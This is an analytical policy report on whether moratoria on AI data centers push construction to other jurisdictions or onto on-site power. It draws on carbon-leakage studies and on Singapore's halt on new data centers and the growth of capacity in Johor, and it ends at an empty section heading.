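# Compute pauses, relocation and on-site power: do limits on AI data centers push them elsewhere or off the grid?

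## What a compute pause is and how its side effects are measured

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest, called hyperscale in the industry, hold at least 5,000 servers, and some cover a million square feet. Training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models takes a lot of computing capacity, or "compute", and the electricity demand of data centers has grown with it. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for the US Congress, cites a Department of Energy study that estimated data centers used about 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 and projected they would use 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030.

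Growth on that scale has met resistance, mostly over electricity bills, water and pollution, though some opponents object to AI itself. A compute pause is a temporary government halt on building, permitting or connecting large data centers, whatever the motive. By late July 2026, at least 15 US states had considered one and at least 100 localities had approved one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

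Developers can respond to a pause in two ways that would undo some of its intended benefits. They can build in another jurisdiction, which is called displacement, or leakage by economists who study emissions. Or they can stay and generate their own power, outside the authority of grid regulators. Supporters of pauses share these concerns. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for campaigners and lawmakers, warns that a county's pause may push a project into an adjacent area with weaker protections, and uses this risk to argue for state and national pauses. Ramanan (2026), writing for the Clean Energy Group, warns that data centers bringing their own power could worsen local air quality unless regulators also limit emissions.

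### What different pauses stop

The broadest pauses stop construction. *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*, Stateside's survey of state bills, reports that Michigan's House Bill 5594 would bar the approval and operation of data centers until April 2027, and that Oklahoma's Senate Bill 1488 would impose a moratorium until 2029. A federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would halt construction nationwide. Developers can't avoid a construction ban by generating power on site, so they would have to build outside the area the pause covers.

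Towns and counties mostly act through land-use approval. In June 2025 DeKalb County, Georgia, stopped accepting, granting or denying data center applications for 100 days, including those for rezonings, building permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. Existing data centers could keep operating. State law often caps these pauses at a year, and a local government lowers its risk of owing landowners compensation if it exempts applications already on file. So a local pause tends to be short and to miss the projects furthest along, and it applies only within the town or county that adopts it.

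Authorities can also pause interconnection, the study and approval process by which a large customer or a power plant joins the grid, without changing zoning. The utility AEP Ohio had a moratorium on new data center connections until July 2025, and in August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered a pause pending an audit of the data centers in the state grid operator's connection process. This kind of pause does not stop a site that generates its own power and never applies to join the grid. For that reason, the AI Now Institute wants states to review every project of 20 megawatts (MW) or more, including those that make their own power. ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and Land Use* describes a Maryland bill, House Bill 120, that would stop construction until the legislature passes rules on on-site power and on placing data centers beside power plants.

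Governments can also withhold environmental permits, as New York's July 2026 order does for data centers of about 50 MW or more. A permit pause may also stop data centers from generating their own power, depending on how it is written. A gas plant needs an air permit (official permission to emit pollutants), so a pause that covers the power plant as well as the computer halls blocks both.

The last kind controls chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a regime in which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track chip production so that new chips go nowhere else. Running existing models would remain legal. The approach is appealing because few factories make high-end AI chips and few suppliers sell those factories memory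 and lithography machines, so a developer can find another county much more easily than another source of chips. But smuggling would weaken the scheme, as would states that refuse to cooperate or stockpile chips before the rules take effect. Barnett also argues that a state that slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint would require international verification.

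### Who oversees a data center's power

*Governing the Energy Bottleneck* (Wiseman and McHale, 2026) describes American electricity governance as piecemeal, with decisions split among federal, state and private bodies.

The site buys power from the local utility, which has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its territory. The state utility regulator, usually a public utility commission, approves the utility's prices, so it strongly influences whether the data center or other customers pay for new lines and plants. In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale market. Before a large customer connects, the operator or the utility studies whether the system can carry the extra demand at peak hours, typically the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. If it can't, the customer waits for new equipment. The Federal Energy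 Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the operators' rules and interstate transmission, except in most of Texas, whose grid is separate from those of neighboring states.

A local zoning board or county commission decides whether a data center may be built on a site. The air regulator, normally a state agency applying the federal Clean Air Act, issues permits for equipment that burns fuel. At most data centers that equipment has been backup diesel engines, and the permits have set light requirements. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and its environmental agency listed 184 preconstruction air permits for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). The vast majority of the data center permits it had issued covered backup engines.

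Behind-the-meter generation means power made on the customer's side of the utility meter, usually on site. Its legal consequences depend heavily on whether the site is connected to the public grid. Many sites with their own plant keep a connection for backup or to sell surplus power. They still go through a utility study, pay regulated prices for the power they draw, and in some states must cut their demand in an emergency. An off-grid site ("islanded" in Irish documents) has no connection, so it largely avoids the connection study with its costs and delays, the commission's prices, and the grid operator's power to curtail its demand.

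The air regulator's role grows in exchange. A turbine that runs day and night emits far more than an engine that starts only in an outage. If its emissions exceed certain thresholds, the plant needs a major-source permit before construction, under a program called New Source Review, and another permit to operate. Local zoning, where it exists, still applies. Texas has no state siting law for such plants, and the air permit has become the main state approval that can affect a large private power campus there, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede from the power*.

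Self-generation also does not always free a site from the utility regulator. Where a single utility both makes and sells power, state law often lets others supply electricity only under narrow exceptions, such as for a customer that owns its plant. The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that this makes ownership a central question long before construction begins. But a research note for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) lists Nevada, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Texas and Utah as states that have made off-grid or behind-the-meter supply easier for data centers. Federal policy also favors such supply to a degree. A voluntary White House pledge of March 2026 called on AI companies to build, bring or buy all the energy they need. Some on-site power plants are therefore a response to what officials asked for rather than an evasion.

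### The accounting

The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, defined carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries that take action divided by the fall inside them. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* gives the example of a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tons while emissions elsewhere rise by 95. The policy still cuts total emissions by 5 tons, but few politicians would want to defend it. If emissions elsewhere rise by only 20 or 30 tons, the net cut is considerable, but the policy might still be rejected if the debate focuses only on leakage.

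Data centers need a second term, because a developer can get round a pause without going anywhere. Start from the capacity that the pause stops. Because of the pause, developers build a share *m* of it elsewhere, which is the displacement rate, and a share *s* at home on its own power. Let h_m be the harm done by a unit of relocated capacity, relative to a unit of the original project, and h_s the same for self-powered capacity. Then:

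Share of harm avoided = 1 − m·h_m − s·h_s

Suppose, for illustration, that half the stopped capacity moves to places where power is 20% dirtier (m = 0.5, h_m = 1.2), and a fifth stays in place but runs on turbines that pollute 50% more than the original supply (s = 0.2, h_s = 1.5). Developers never build the remaining 30%, yet the pause avoids only 10% of the pollution. If m rises to 0.6 and s stays the same, the pause increases pollution by 2%.

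| Illustrative case | m·h_m | s·h_s | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution, m = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 10% |
| Pollution, m = 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.30 | −2% |
| Total AI compute, m = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 30% |
| Total AI compute, m = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 20% |

The lower half of the table applies to a government that wants to limit total AI compute. A chip does the same calculations wherever it sits and whatever powers it, so both h values equal 1. A pause can therefore increase total compute only if developers end up building more than it stopped. It can increase pollution even if they build less, provided the replacements are dirty enough. If developers replace 70% of the stopped capacity, pollution rises only when the replacements emit, on average, more than 1.43 times as much per unit of capacity as the original projects would have (1 divided by 0.7).

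These values depend on the aim of the pause. An off-grid site puts no demand on the local grid, so its h_s is close to zero for grid strain, but it may be well above 1 for local air pollution. A project that moves to the next county but stays with the same utility may affect household bills as much as it would have at the original site. For a government that wants to keep chips where it can monitor them, h_m could exceed 1. Barnett warns that enough untracked hardware in uncooperative states could make tracking infeasible. People can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a pause worked even if they agree on how much capacity moved.

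The likely size of *m* depends partly on economics, and the closest published model concerns oil. In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) modeled the retirement of a producing oil field. The price rises a little, so other producers pump more and buyers use less. If S is how strongly other producers respond to the price and D is how strongly buyers do, leakage equals S / (S + D), so equal responses give leakage of one half. Leakage reaches 100% only if buyers ignore price or if other producers can expand at no extra cost, and Prest and colleagues consider both implausible for oil. In their central estimates, the net cut is 40% to 50% of the retired barrel's life-cycle emissions, and emissions fell in nearly 99% of their 1.53 million simulations.

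They also found that the emissions saved depend on which oil replaces the retired barrel, which h_m accounts for in the formula. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands accounts for about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. Retiring it saves about 350 kilograms if a random mix of the world's fields makes up the shortfall, and about 280 if other oil sands do.

The percentages do not apply to data centers, but the reasoning does. For one county among many with cheap land and spare power, other sites can expand at almost no extra cost, so *m* could come close to 1. A large state or a whole country has fewer good substitutes, which should lower *m*. But if chips rather than sites are the scarce input, those meant for a stopped data center may simply go to another one, and most of the compute is still installed even though no developer has visibly moved a project.

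### What would have happened anyway

Every term in the formula depends on what developers would have built, and where, without the restriction. Announcements are a poor guide to this. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which Goldman Sachs expected only about 50% to 60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to come online on time. Other forecasts were lower. Suppose a pause freezes applications for 1,000 MW, of which only 500 MW would ever have been built. If this causes 300 MW to be built across the border, displacement is 30% of the applications but 60% of the capacity the pause actually stopped. Prest and colleagues similarly point out that retiring oil fields that were about to close saves nothing.

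It is just as easy to blame a pause for moves that would have happened anyway. Some analysts already expected data centers to spread into rural areas, because developers wait too long for power in the traditional hubs. Developers are also planning on-site generation for reasons other than pauses. In one industry database that Lawson and colleagues cite, developers intended to use behind-the-meter power for a quarter of planned data center capacity, though only about 2% of that announced generation was running by mid-2026. A gas plant built after a pause counts toward *s* only if the pause caused it to be built.

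Direct observation is rarely enough to measure a pause's side effects. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more, nobody can see the link, so economists have to model it. With data centers, an investigator can sometimes follow a named project from one site to the next, which is better evidence than oil economists usually get. But this doesn't show what the developer would otherwise have done, and it misses any effects through prices or chip deliveries. According to Resources for the Future, models made before a climate policy takes effect usually predict more leakage than later studies find.

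A developer who keeps the land and builds when the pause ends has not relocated, and the formula counts that capacity as avoided only while the pause lasts. In the first illustration, 30% of the capacity neither moved nor switched to on-site power. If two-thirds of that is later built where it was planned, the pause avoids 30% of the compute while in force and 10% in the long run. The 30% figure matters most to someone who wants time to study AI risks or build transmission lines, while the 10% figure is a better guide to lasting pollution.

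A delayed project may also return under stricter rules. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's advice to clients, says that many jurisdictions drop their pauses once they adopt permanent standards, and that those standards may matter more to a developer than the pause did. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500. Even if every paused project moves elsewhere, the buildout can slow somewhat, because developers who move have to find land, permits and power again.

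A pause can also be less effective if developers expect it and rush for approvals. This would resemble the "green paradox" that economists have long worried about, in which oil producers who expect strict climate rules pump faster before the rules arrive. WilmerHale advises developers to obtain key permits and document their spending early, so that they can claim a legal right to continue if a moratorium follows. Capacity that avoids a pause this way appears in neither *m* nor *s*, but it reduces how much the pause can stop.

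## Carbon pricing in Europe and the United States: how much activity moved

Carbon pricing provides the best-measured evidence on whether industry moves when rules differ between places, because economists have had time to see where production went. The European Union has charged companies for emitting carbon dioxide since 2005, and parts of the United States followed, while many of their neighbors and trading partners charged nothing.

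They set out to test the pollution haven hypothesis. A government that makes polluters pay raises its own producers' costs. If goods can move freely, places with weaker rules gain an advantage in making the most polluting goods, specialize in them, and export them to the stricter place. The stricter place then loses jobs, with little gain for the climate. This prediction assumes frictionless trade, but companies have to pay to move, and moving may cost more than the carbon bill.

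Most of the evidence comes from cap-and-trade systems, in which a government caps total emissions and issues a matching number of allowances, each permitting one ton. Companies buy and sell the allowances, which puts a price on emitting.

### Power plants and factories in the United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative has capped emissions from power plants of 25 MW or more in a group of northeastern states since 2009. Pennsylvania and Ohio were outside the cap in its early years, but transmission lines connect them to the states inside it. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) compares plants in the capped states, plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio, and plants in states that the program should not have affected. This method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the policy's effect on each of the first two groups by subtracting the change in the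 third group from the change in that group.

*Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), an early version of the work, reported plants' output as a share of their maximum. That share fell by 10 percentage points at coal plants in the capped states and rose by 12 points at efficient gas plants in Pennsylvania and 6 points at those in Ohio. *Cap-and-trade, clean energy, and negative leakage* (Stump, 2025) reports the final estimates as a cut of 8.8 million tons inside the region and an increase of 4.5 million tons in Pennsylvania and Ohio. About half of the cut therefore leaked, compared with a quarter to a third in the 2015 calculation. Total emissions still fell by 4.3 million tons because gas replaced coal. For the same reason, probably well over half of the region's lost power generation moved.

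Cheap shale gas arrived in the same years and would have made Pennsylvania's gas plants run more anyway. Fell and Maniloff controlled for coal and gas prices, and found that power flows from Pennsylvania and Ohio to the capped states rose relative to other uncapped regions, which cheap gas alone does not easily explain. Other estimates for electricity are of similar size. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022) cites a later study of the northeastern program that put leakage between 43% and 85%. Resources for the Future modeled a New York program in *Prioritizing Justice in New York's Cap-Trade-and-Invest* and found that emissions increases outside the state offset about 43% of the cuts from including the power sector.

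California's system, which began enforcing its cap in 2013, also covers large factories and refineries. In *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021) followed 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Companies that could not easily raise outside money cut emissions at their California plants by 33% relative to plants in other states. Emissions at their plants elsewhere rose by 29% relative to plants whose owners had no presence in California. Companies that could easily raise outside money made no measurable change in either place.

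Bartram and colleagues attribute the difference to how each group allocates capital. A company with ample finance runs every plant that makes money, so a new cost in California gives it no reason to produce more in Texas. A company short of finance has to rank its plants, and the carbon price moves California down the ranking. These companies mostly shifted output to plants that did similar work and had unused capacity. Their total emissions rose by as much as 21%, so leakage among them exceeded 100%. This is a large response to a cost that Bartram and colleagues equate to a 4% rise in interest expenses. The finding is based on three years of data after the cap took effect and covers only some listed companies, so it does not give a leakage rate for California's program as a whole.

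### Trade and multinationals in Europe

The EU's system covers about 14,000 power stations and industrial sites in 31 countries. If it were pushing production abroad, Europe should import more of the goods whose makers pay most for carbon. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, tested this with a global trade database, measuring both the value of goods and the carbon emitted in making them. Using four measures of how strict the rules were, they found no evidence of leakage in either Europe's net trade or trade between pairs of countries. Similar costs across industries do not explain this result, since their preliminary work found that carbon costs ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price, with no link to import patterns.

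Trade data can miss a company that shifts work among its own sites. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) looked for such shifts in the emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported by region between 2007 and 2014. About a quarter of the companies owned sites under the EU system. If those companies were moving emissions abroad, Europe's share of their total should have fallen faster than at the other companies. It did not, even in industries that the European Commission considers most at risk, and the estimates rule out leakage above 14%. Regulated companies also cut emissions outside Europe, perhaps because they used cleaner technology at all their sites.

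The companies reported their own emissions, but the figures closely track the audited European records. A more serious limit is that the study measures only shifts within a company, so it would miss a European firm losing customers to a foreign competitor. Naegele and Zaklan's trade data would show such losses, so the two null results support each other. But both results come from a mild policy. The average carbon price in the multinational study was about €10 a ton, and governments gave vulnerable industries generous free allowances.

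Newer work finds more movement. Wang (2025) found in *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments* that Europe's imports of carbon-intensive inputs from emerging economies grew faster for a time after EU carbon policy tightened. Böning, di Nino and Folger conclude in *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* that the system cut Europe's emissions but led to more carbon-intensive imports. Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Global Spillovers of Carbon Taxes* describes evidence of leakage to developing countries. Emissions at multinationals' African subsidiaries rose as their European operations faced higher carbon prices.

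*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), the most recent review, covers 64 studies. Models predicted leakage rates from −8% to 90%, averaging 27%. The review also pooled results from studies of what actually happened, grouped by the kind of movement. The effects below are not leakage rates, and they measure different outcomes, so the useful comparison is whether each interval excludes zero.

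| What the studies tracked | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Power trade between US states | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions shifted within companies | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Investment is the only activity that clearly moved, and it is the closest match to what a compute pause would affect, since a pause stops new buildings and leaves existing ones running. Companies under China's regional pilot systems set up more subsidiaries outside the regulated regions, even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 a ton. In Europe the effect was stronger in industries that trade heavily or have little capital tied to one place. The total may still be small. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier version of D'Arcangelo and Galeotti's *Environmental policy and investment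 location* (2025) found that the EU system pushed some investment elsewhere, mostly in polluting industries, but little overall.

### What makes an activity easy to move

Pennsylvania's gas plants could replace northeastern coal power quickly because they already existed and had spare capacity. The constrained companies in California likewise shifted work to underused plants. By contrast, a European steelmaker that wants to leave usually has to build a new plant or give up the business to a competitor.

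Electricity is also cheap to transport where the lines exist, and customers cannot tell where it came from. Maniloff and Fell concluded that carbon policies are especially prone to leakage when the grid extends beyond the area the policy covers. Steel and cement cost more to ship, and their buyers may care about quality or delivery times.

Leakage also depends on how much of the world a policy covers. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, it fell by almost 5 percentage points for every additional 10 percentage points of world emissions under the policy. In one of those models, leakage through lost competitiveness was 28% when the EU acted without China and 3% when China joined. Free allowances complicate the comparison between power and manufacturing because they protected European factories from part of the carbon cost. Without this subsidy, more manufacturing might have moved.

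Data centers resemble power plants in some of these respects. Their output is data, which travels over fiber-optic cable at very little cost. How far a data center can be from its users depends on the work it does. Training an AI model takes weeks or months and produces a file that the developer can copy anywhere, so a training site can be thousands of miles from any user. But the chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so developers generally want them on one site or a few closely linked ones. That requires a large block of power in one place, which rules out many otherwise suitable locations.

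Services that answer users are harder to move, though often only slightly. Light in fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a data center 1,000 kilometers away adds roughly 10 milliseconds to each round trip. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice that delay, but it would matter to a trading firm and may matter for a service that passes many messages back and forth before it responds. Laws that require companies to store certain data within a country can prevent a move abroad, but rarely one to the next county or state.

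Data centers differ most from power plants in their spare capacity. A developer whose project stops can't just switch to an idle data center nearby, though a company already developing several sites can expand one of the others. The largest AI companies can raise money easily, which would put them in the group that Bartram and colleagues found did not shift production. But if they are short of chips, they too have to choose which sites get them first.

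Most American pauses cover a single town or county, a much smaller area than the northeastern carbon market. In terms of area covered, the evidence from power generation is a better guide to these local pauses than the evidence from European manufacturing, which is more relevant to a pause across a whole country or continent.

### From a price to a halt

A carbon price is weaker evidence about an outright halt, because a company facing a price can pay it and stay. Suppose that a project is worth *V* at its original site and that moving it would cost *C*. Under a carbon price the company moves only if its carbon bill exceeds *C*. Under a halt it cannot pay to stay, so it compares moving with waiting. If a share *d* of the project's value survives the wait, the company moves when:

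V − C > d·V, or equivalently C < (1 − d)·V

If a $1 billion project would cost $150 million to move, a $50 million carbon bill would not make the company move it. A short pause that cut the project's value by 10% would not either, because waiting would lose only $100 million. A longer pause that cut the value by 30%, or $300 million, would make moving the better choice. If moving cost more than $1 billion, the company would never move, however long the pause lasted.

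So neither the low European estimates nor the high ones for electricity show whether data centers would leave under a halt. The electricity estimates are inconclusive because power companies had no reason to wait for the carbon price to end. Much depends on how much developers lose by waiting. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and developers are racing one another, which suggests that *d* falls fast. Doubt about whether a pause will end on schedule also makes *d* fall fast.

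We also can't predict the effects of a stricter policy by simply scaling up the carbon results. Chen and colleagues found that higher carbon prices were not associated with more leakage in the models, and investment moved under China's pilots even though the carbon price was very low. A carbon price also gives companies a reason to clean up production where they are, an option that a construction ban doesn't offer.

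### Charging at the border

The standard remedy for leakage is a border adjustment. The government charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, so a producer gains nothing by moving abroad to serve the same customers. The EU has applied such a charge to carbon-intensive imports since January 2026, according to *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation*. The charge will gradually replace free allowances for heavy industry (Science Media Center, 2025). It began without a rebate for exporters, so it does less for European companies that sell to the rest of the world. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border adjustments lowered leakage by about 8 percentage points but did not eliminate it.

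Since 2013, California has required companies that import electricity to hold allowances for the emissions from producing it, just as power plants in the state must. The rule covers imports because California buys so much of its power from other states. Its weakness is what economists call resource shuffling. Suppose a coal plant in another state sells to California while a hydroelectric dam sells to local customers. If the two swap customers, California's recorded emissions fall even though both plants run as before.

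Lo Prete and colleagues found signs of some shuffling. Their simulation predicted leakage of 96% in 2013 and 83% in 2016. When they compared western power plants with similar ones on the eastern and Texas grids, the data were consistent with leakage anywhere from 41% to 218% in 2013 and from 17% to 177% in 2016. Those ranges are too wide to show whether California's program cut emissions across the western grid. The researchers suggest limiting importers' ability to claim a default emission rate instead of a plant's actual emissions.

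AI services would be at least as easy to shuffle. If a government charged for computing done in unrestricted places, a provider could serve customers in that jurisdiction from its older, compliant data centers and everyone else from the new ones. A county could not impose such a charge. A national government has more options, such as banning chip exports to countries without comparable rules.

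## Singapore's halt on new data centers and the growth of Johor

Singapore paused most new data centers in 2019. The pause is a more direct test of displacement than a carbon price because it was an outright halt that applied specifically to data centers. Over the next seven years Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, went from almost no data centers to roughly as much operating capacity as Singapore, by one count. Nat Purser, in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, treats the episode as a warning about an American moratorium. But Johor's growth had several causes, and most of it came after Singapore lifted the pause.

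### From a halt to rationing

The Ministry of Trade and Industry told parliament in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) that the government had stopped releasing state land for data centers and stopped their development on existing state land. The government had approved 14 data centers with 768 MW of capacity on state land in five years, up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five. Data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, according to ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*. Developers could still finish projects that already had approval, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*, so the halt did not immediately end the supply of new space.

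By January 2022 the ministry had finished its review. Singapore then had more than 70 data centers with about 1,000 MW of capacity, and MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) announced that the country would be "more selective" about new ones.

In July 2022 the government began awarding new data center capacity by competition. The Economic Development Board (EDB) required applicants to achieve a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower (EDB, 2022). PUE is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a site at 1.3 uses 0.3 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every unit used for computing. Applicants also needed the top rating under Singapore's green building scheme for data centers, a plan to decarbonize, and some wider benefit to the economy. The board received more than 20 proposals. It awarded about 80 MW to four of them,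 according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023).

The second round was larger and stricter. EDB's *Launch of second Data Centre* (2025) offered at least 200 MW, lowered the PUE limit to 1.25, and required at least half the power to come from green sources such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen. In August 2026 four operators received 50 MW each, all on Jurong Island, an energy and chemicals hub. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second Data Centre* (2026) says the next review, in 18 to 24 months, will determine whether to hold another round.

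Together, the two competitions released about 280 MW in the four years after the pause ended. Companies with exceptional offers can apply through a separate scheme, but the competitions are the main route. Most developers who waited out the pause hoping to build as before would have been disappointed.

### Growth across the strait

Johor had 10 MW of operating data center capacity at the start of 2021, according to the research firm DC Byte, cited in W.Media's *Johor* (2024). The later figures below come from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, as reported in Yaacob's *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (2026) and DataCenterNews Asia Pacific's *Asia Pacific data centre pipeline hits record 19.4GW* (2026).

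| Date | Operating capacity in Johor |
|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 94 MW |
| End of 2024 | 401 MW |
| End of 2025 | 897 MW |
| Mid-2026 | 1,110 MW |

The same consultancy counted 1,043 MW operating in Singapore at the end of 2025. Singapore's digital ministry gives a higher total of more than 1.4 GW (MDDI, 2026), which would keep the country ahead. The two counts probably define capacity differently.

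Johor has much more capacity on the way, though the total depends on which projects are counted. In mid-2026, Cushman & Wakefield found 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned. A year earlier, DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) had put Johor's total at 5,775 MW, but 60% of that was early-stage, DC Byte's term for projects that still lack something they need, such as land or power. Even finished data centers in Malaysia use only about half the power capacity they declare, according to EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*.

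Batam, an Indonesian island on the other side of Singapore from Johor, is also close to Singapore and has special economic zone status and strong government support. But Singapore's halt has so far led to little data center capacity there. DC Byte found only 8 MW operating in Batam in mid-2025, compared with 487 MW in Johor. Another 20 MW was under construction in Batam, and 435 MW was at earlier stages. DC Byte thinks Batam may be where Johor was three years earlier.

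### How much of the boom came from the halt

Accounts of the boom differ mainly in how much of it they attribute to Singapore's moratorium. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report, calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of the moratorium and values the benefit at US$35 billion. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by a regional economic research organization, says only that the ban "helped boost" investment, and lists it after cheap electricity, plentiful water and proximity to Singapore's undersea cables.

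Some companies that used or sought data center space in Singapore also have a presence in Johor. In its 2021 answer, the trade ministry named Alibaba and the Singaporean internet company SEA among the firms that ran regional business from data centers in Singapore. SEA later became the anchor tenant of a large Johor data center, and Alibaba opened a cloud region in the state. Microsoft and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, both won space in Singapore's first competition and both have data centers in Johor. There were more than 20 proposals for 80 MW, so companies plainly wanted more space in Singapore than they could get. But it is unclear how much of what they built in Johor would otherwise have gone to Singapore.

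Johor's low prices can't explain the timing on their own. Malaysia had far more land than Singapore long before 2019, yet Johor still had almost no data centers in 2020. Singapore's halt may help explain the growth that followed, but so may Malaysian policy. White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?* describes tax allowances of up to 100% of qualifying capital spending and a fast track that cut the wait for a grid connection from 36–48 months to 12. For a developer in a hurry to open, saving two or three years may be worth more than the tax break. A special economic zone agreed in January 2025 added a 5% corporate tax rate for 15 years, according to DC Byte's *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025), but by then Johor already had nearly 400 MW running.

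Because of AI spending, Johor would probably have built a good deal of capacity in these years even without Singapore's halt. In the table, less than a tenth of Johor's mid-2026 capacity was operating in 2023, the year after Singapore reopened. Construction delays explain part of the lag before Johor's growth, as does the approved space that companies could still fill in Singapore. But Johor grew fastest during the worldwide surge in AI spending, which also reached places that Singapore's halt can hardly have affected. Mumbai added 226 MW in 2025, compared with Johor's 496 MW. Thailand, which does not border Singapore, had 859 MW under construction in mid-2026, more than Johor.

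Chinese companies also had their own reasons to build in Malaysia, including access to advanced chips that US export controls kept out of China. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that new US restrictions now put projects that depend on these chips at risk.

Singapore approved 768 MW of data center capacity over five years, or about 154 MW a year. If those five years ended with the ministry's answer in early 2021, they included part of the halt, and the earlier pace could have been as high as 256 MW a year. At those rates, a three-year halt would have stopped roughly 460 to 770 MW. If all of that had gone to Johor, it would account for 41% to 69% of the capacity operating there in mid-2026.

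The rationing since the pause has mattered about as much as the pause itself. At the old pace, Singapore would have approved 610 to 1,020 MW in the four years after the pause, but its competitions awarded 280 MW. Together, the pause and the rationing held back roughly 800 to 1,500 MW. The upper end of that range exceeds Johor's entire operating capacity.

This assumes that Singapore could have kept building at its old pace, which is doubtful. Officials intervened because they thought that pace was unsustainable. Cheam Tat Inn, who runs Equinix's Malaysian business, argued in MetProperty's *Johor Emerges as Data Centre Hotspot as Singapore Hits Capacity Wall* (2025) that Singapore had "essentially reached its physical limits". But the limits were partly a matter of policy. The government later set aside land on Jurong Island for a data center park of up to 700 MW, according to Mingtiandi's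 *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*. AI would also have raised demand above its pre-2019 level.

So the displacement rate could have been high even though the halt explains only part of the boom. Most of the capacity Singapore turned away may well have gone to Johor, along with a larger amount that Singapore would never have hosted. Johor's pipeline of 3,088 MW is nearly three times all the capacity Singapore approved on state land in the decade the ministry described. AMRO's wording fits this explanation better than Reuters's does.

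### Carbon, efficiency and water

Moving a data center from Singapore to Johor probably raises its carbon emissions. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from natural gas, while Peninsular Malaysia still burns a lot of coal, which emits about twice as much carbon dioxide as gas per unit of electricity. A grid that runs half on coal and half on gas emits around 1.5 times as much as one that runs on gas alone, so a reasonable guess for h_m, the relative harm of relocated capacity, is between 1.5 and 2. With those values, the halt increased carbon emissions if more than about half to two-thirds of the stopped capacity moved, which is quite possible here.

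Some operators buy cleaner power than the grid average. Bridge Data Centres told Reuters that solar supplies more than half the electricity for its operations in Johor. Since September 2024, a Malaysian scheme has made such purchases easier by letting companies buy renewable power directly from independent producers. These purchases cut emissions only if they lead to new solar farms rather than just reassigning the output of old ones. Similar reassignment weakened California's rule on imported electricity.

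The right way to judge the halt's effect on energy efficiency is to compare Johor's data centers with the ones Singapore would otherwise have approved in 2019 and 2020, under older standards. Singapore's current PUE limits look far stricter than anything Johor required during its early growth, but they came out of the review that accompanied the halt. A new Johor campus with liquid cooling may waste less energy than the data centers Singapore would have approved, even if it doesn't meet Singapore's current limits.

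Water is more of a local problem. AMRO estimates that every 100 MW of data center capacity needs about 4.2 million liters a day for cooling. The main published criteria for Singapore's two competitions set numerical limits for energy but none for water. Johor at first had few restrictions on either, and by 2025 DC Byte was reporting that developers rushing to open had trouble getting power and water. Some operators have responded by avoiding drinking water. ZDATA, a Chinese company, told Reuters that it uses only treated wastewater, and AirTrunk is helping to build a recycled water system for its campuses.

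### Johor tightens its own rules

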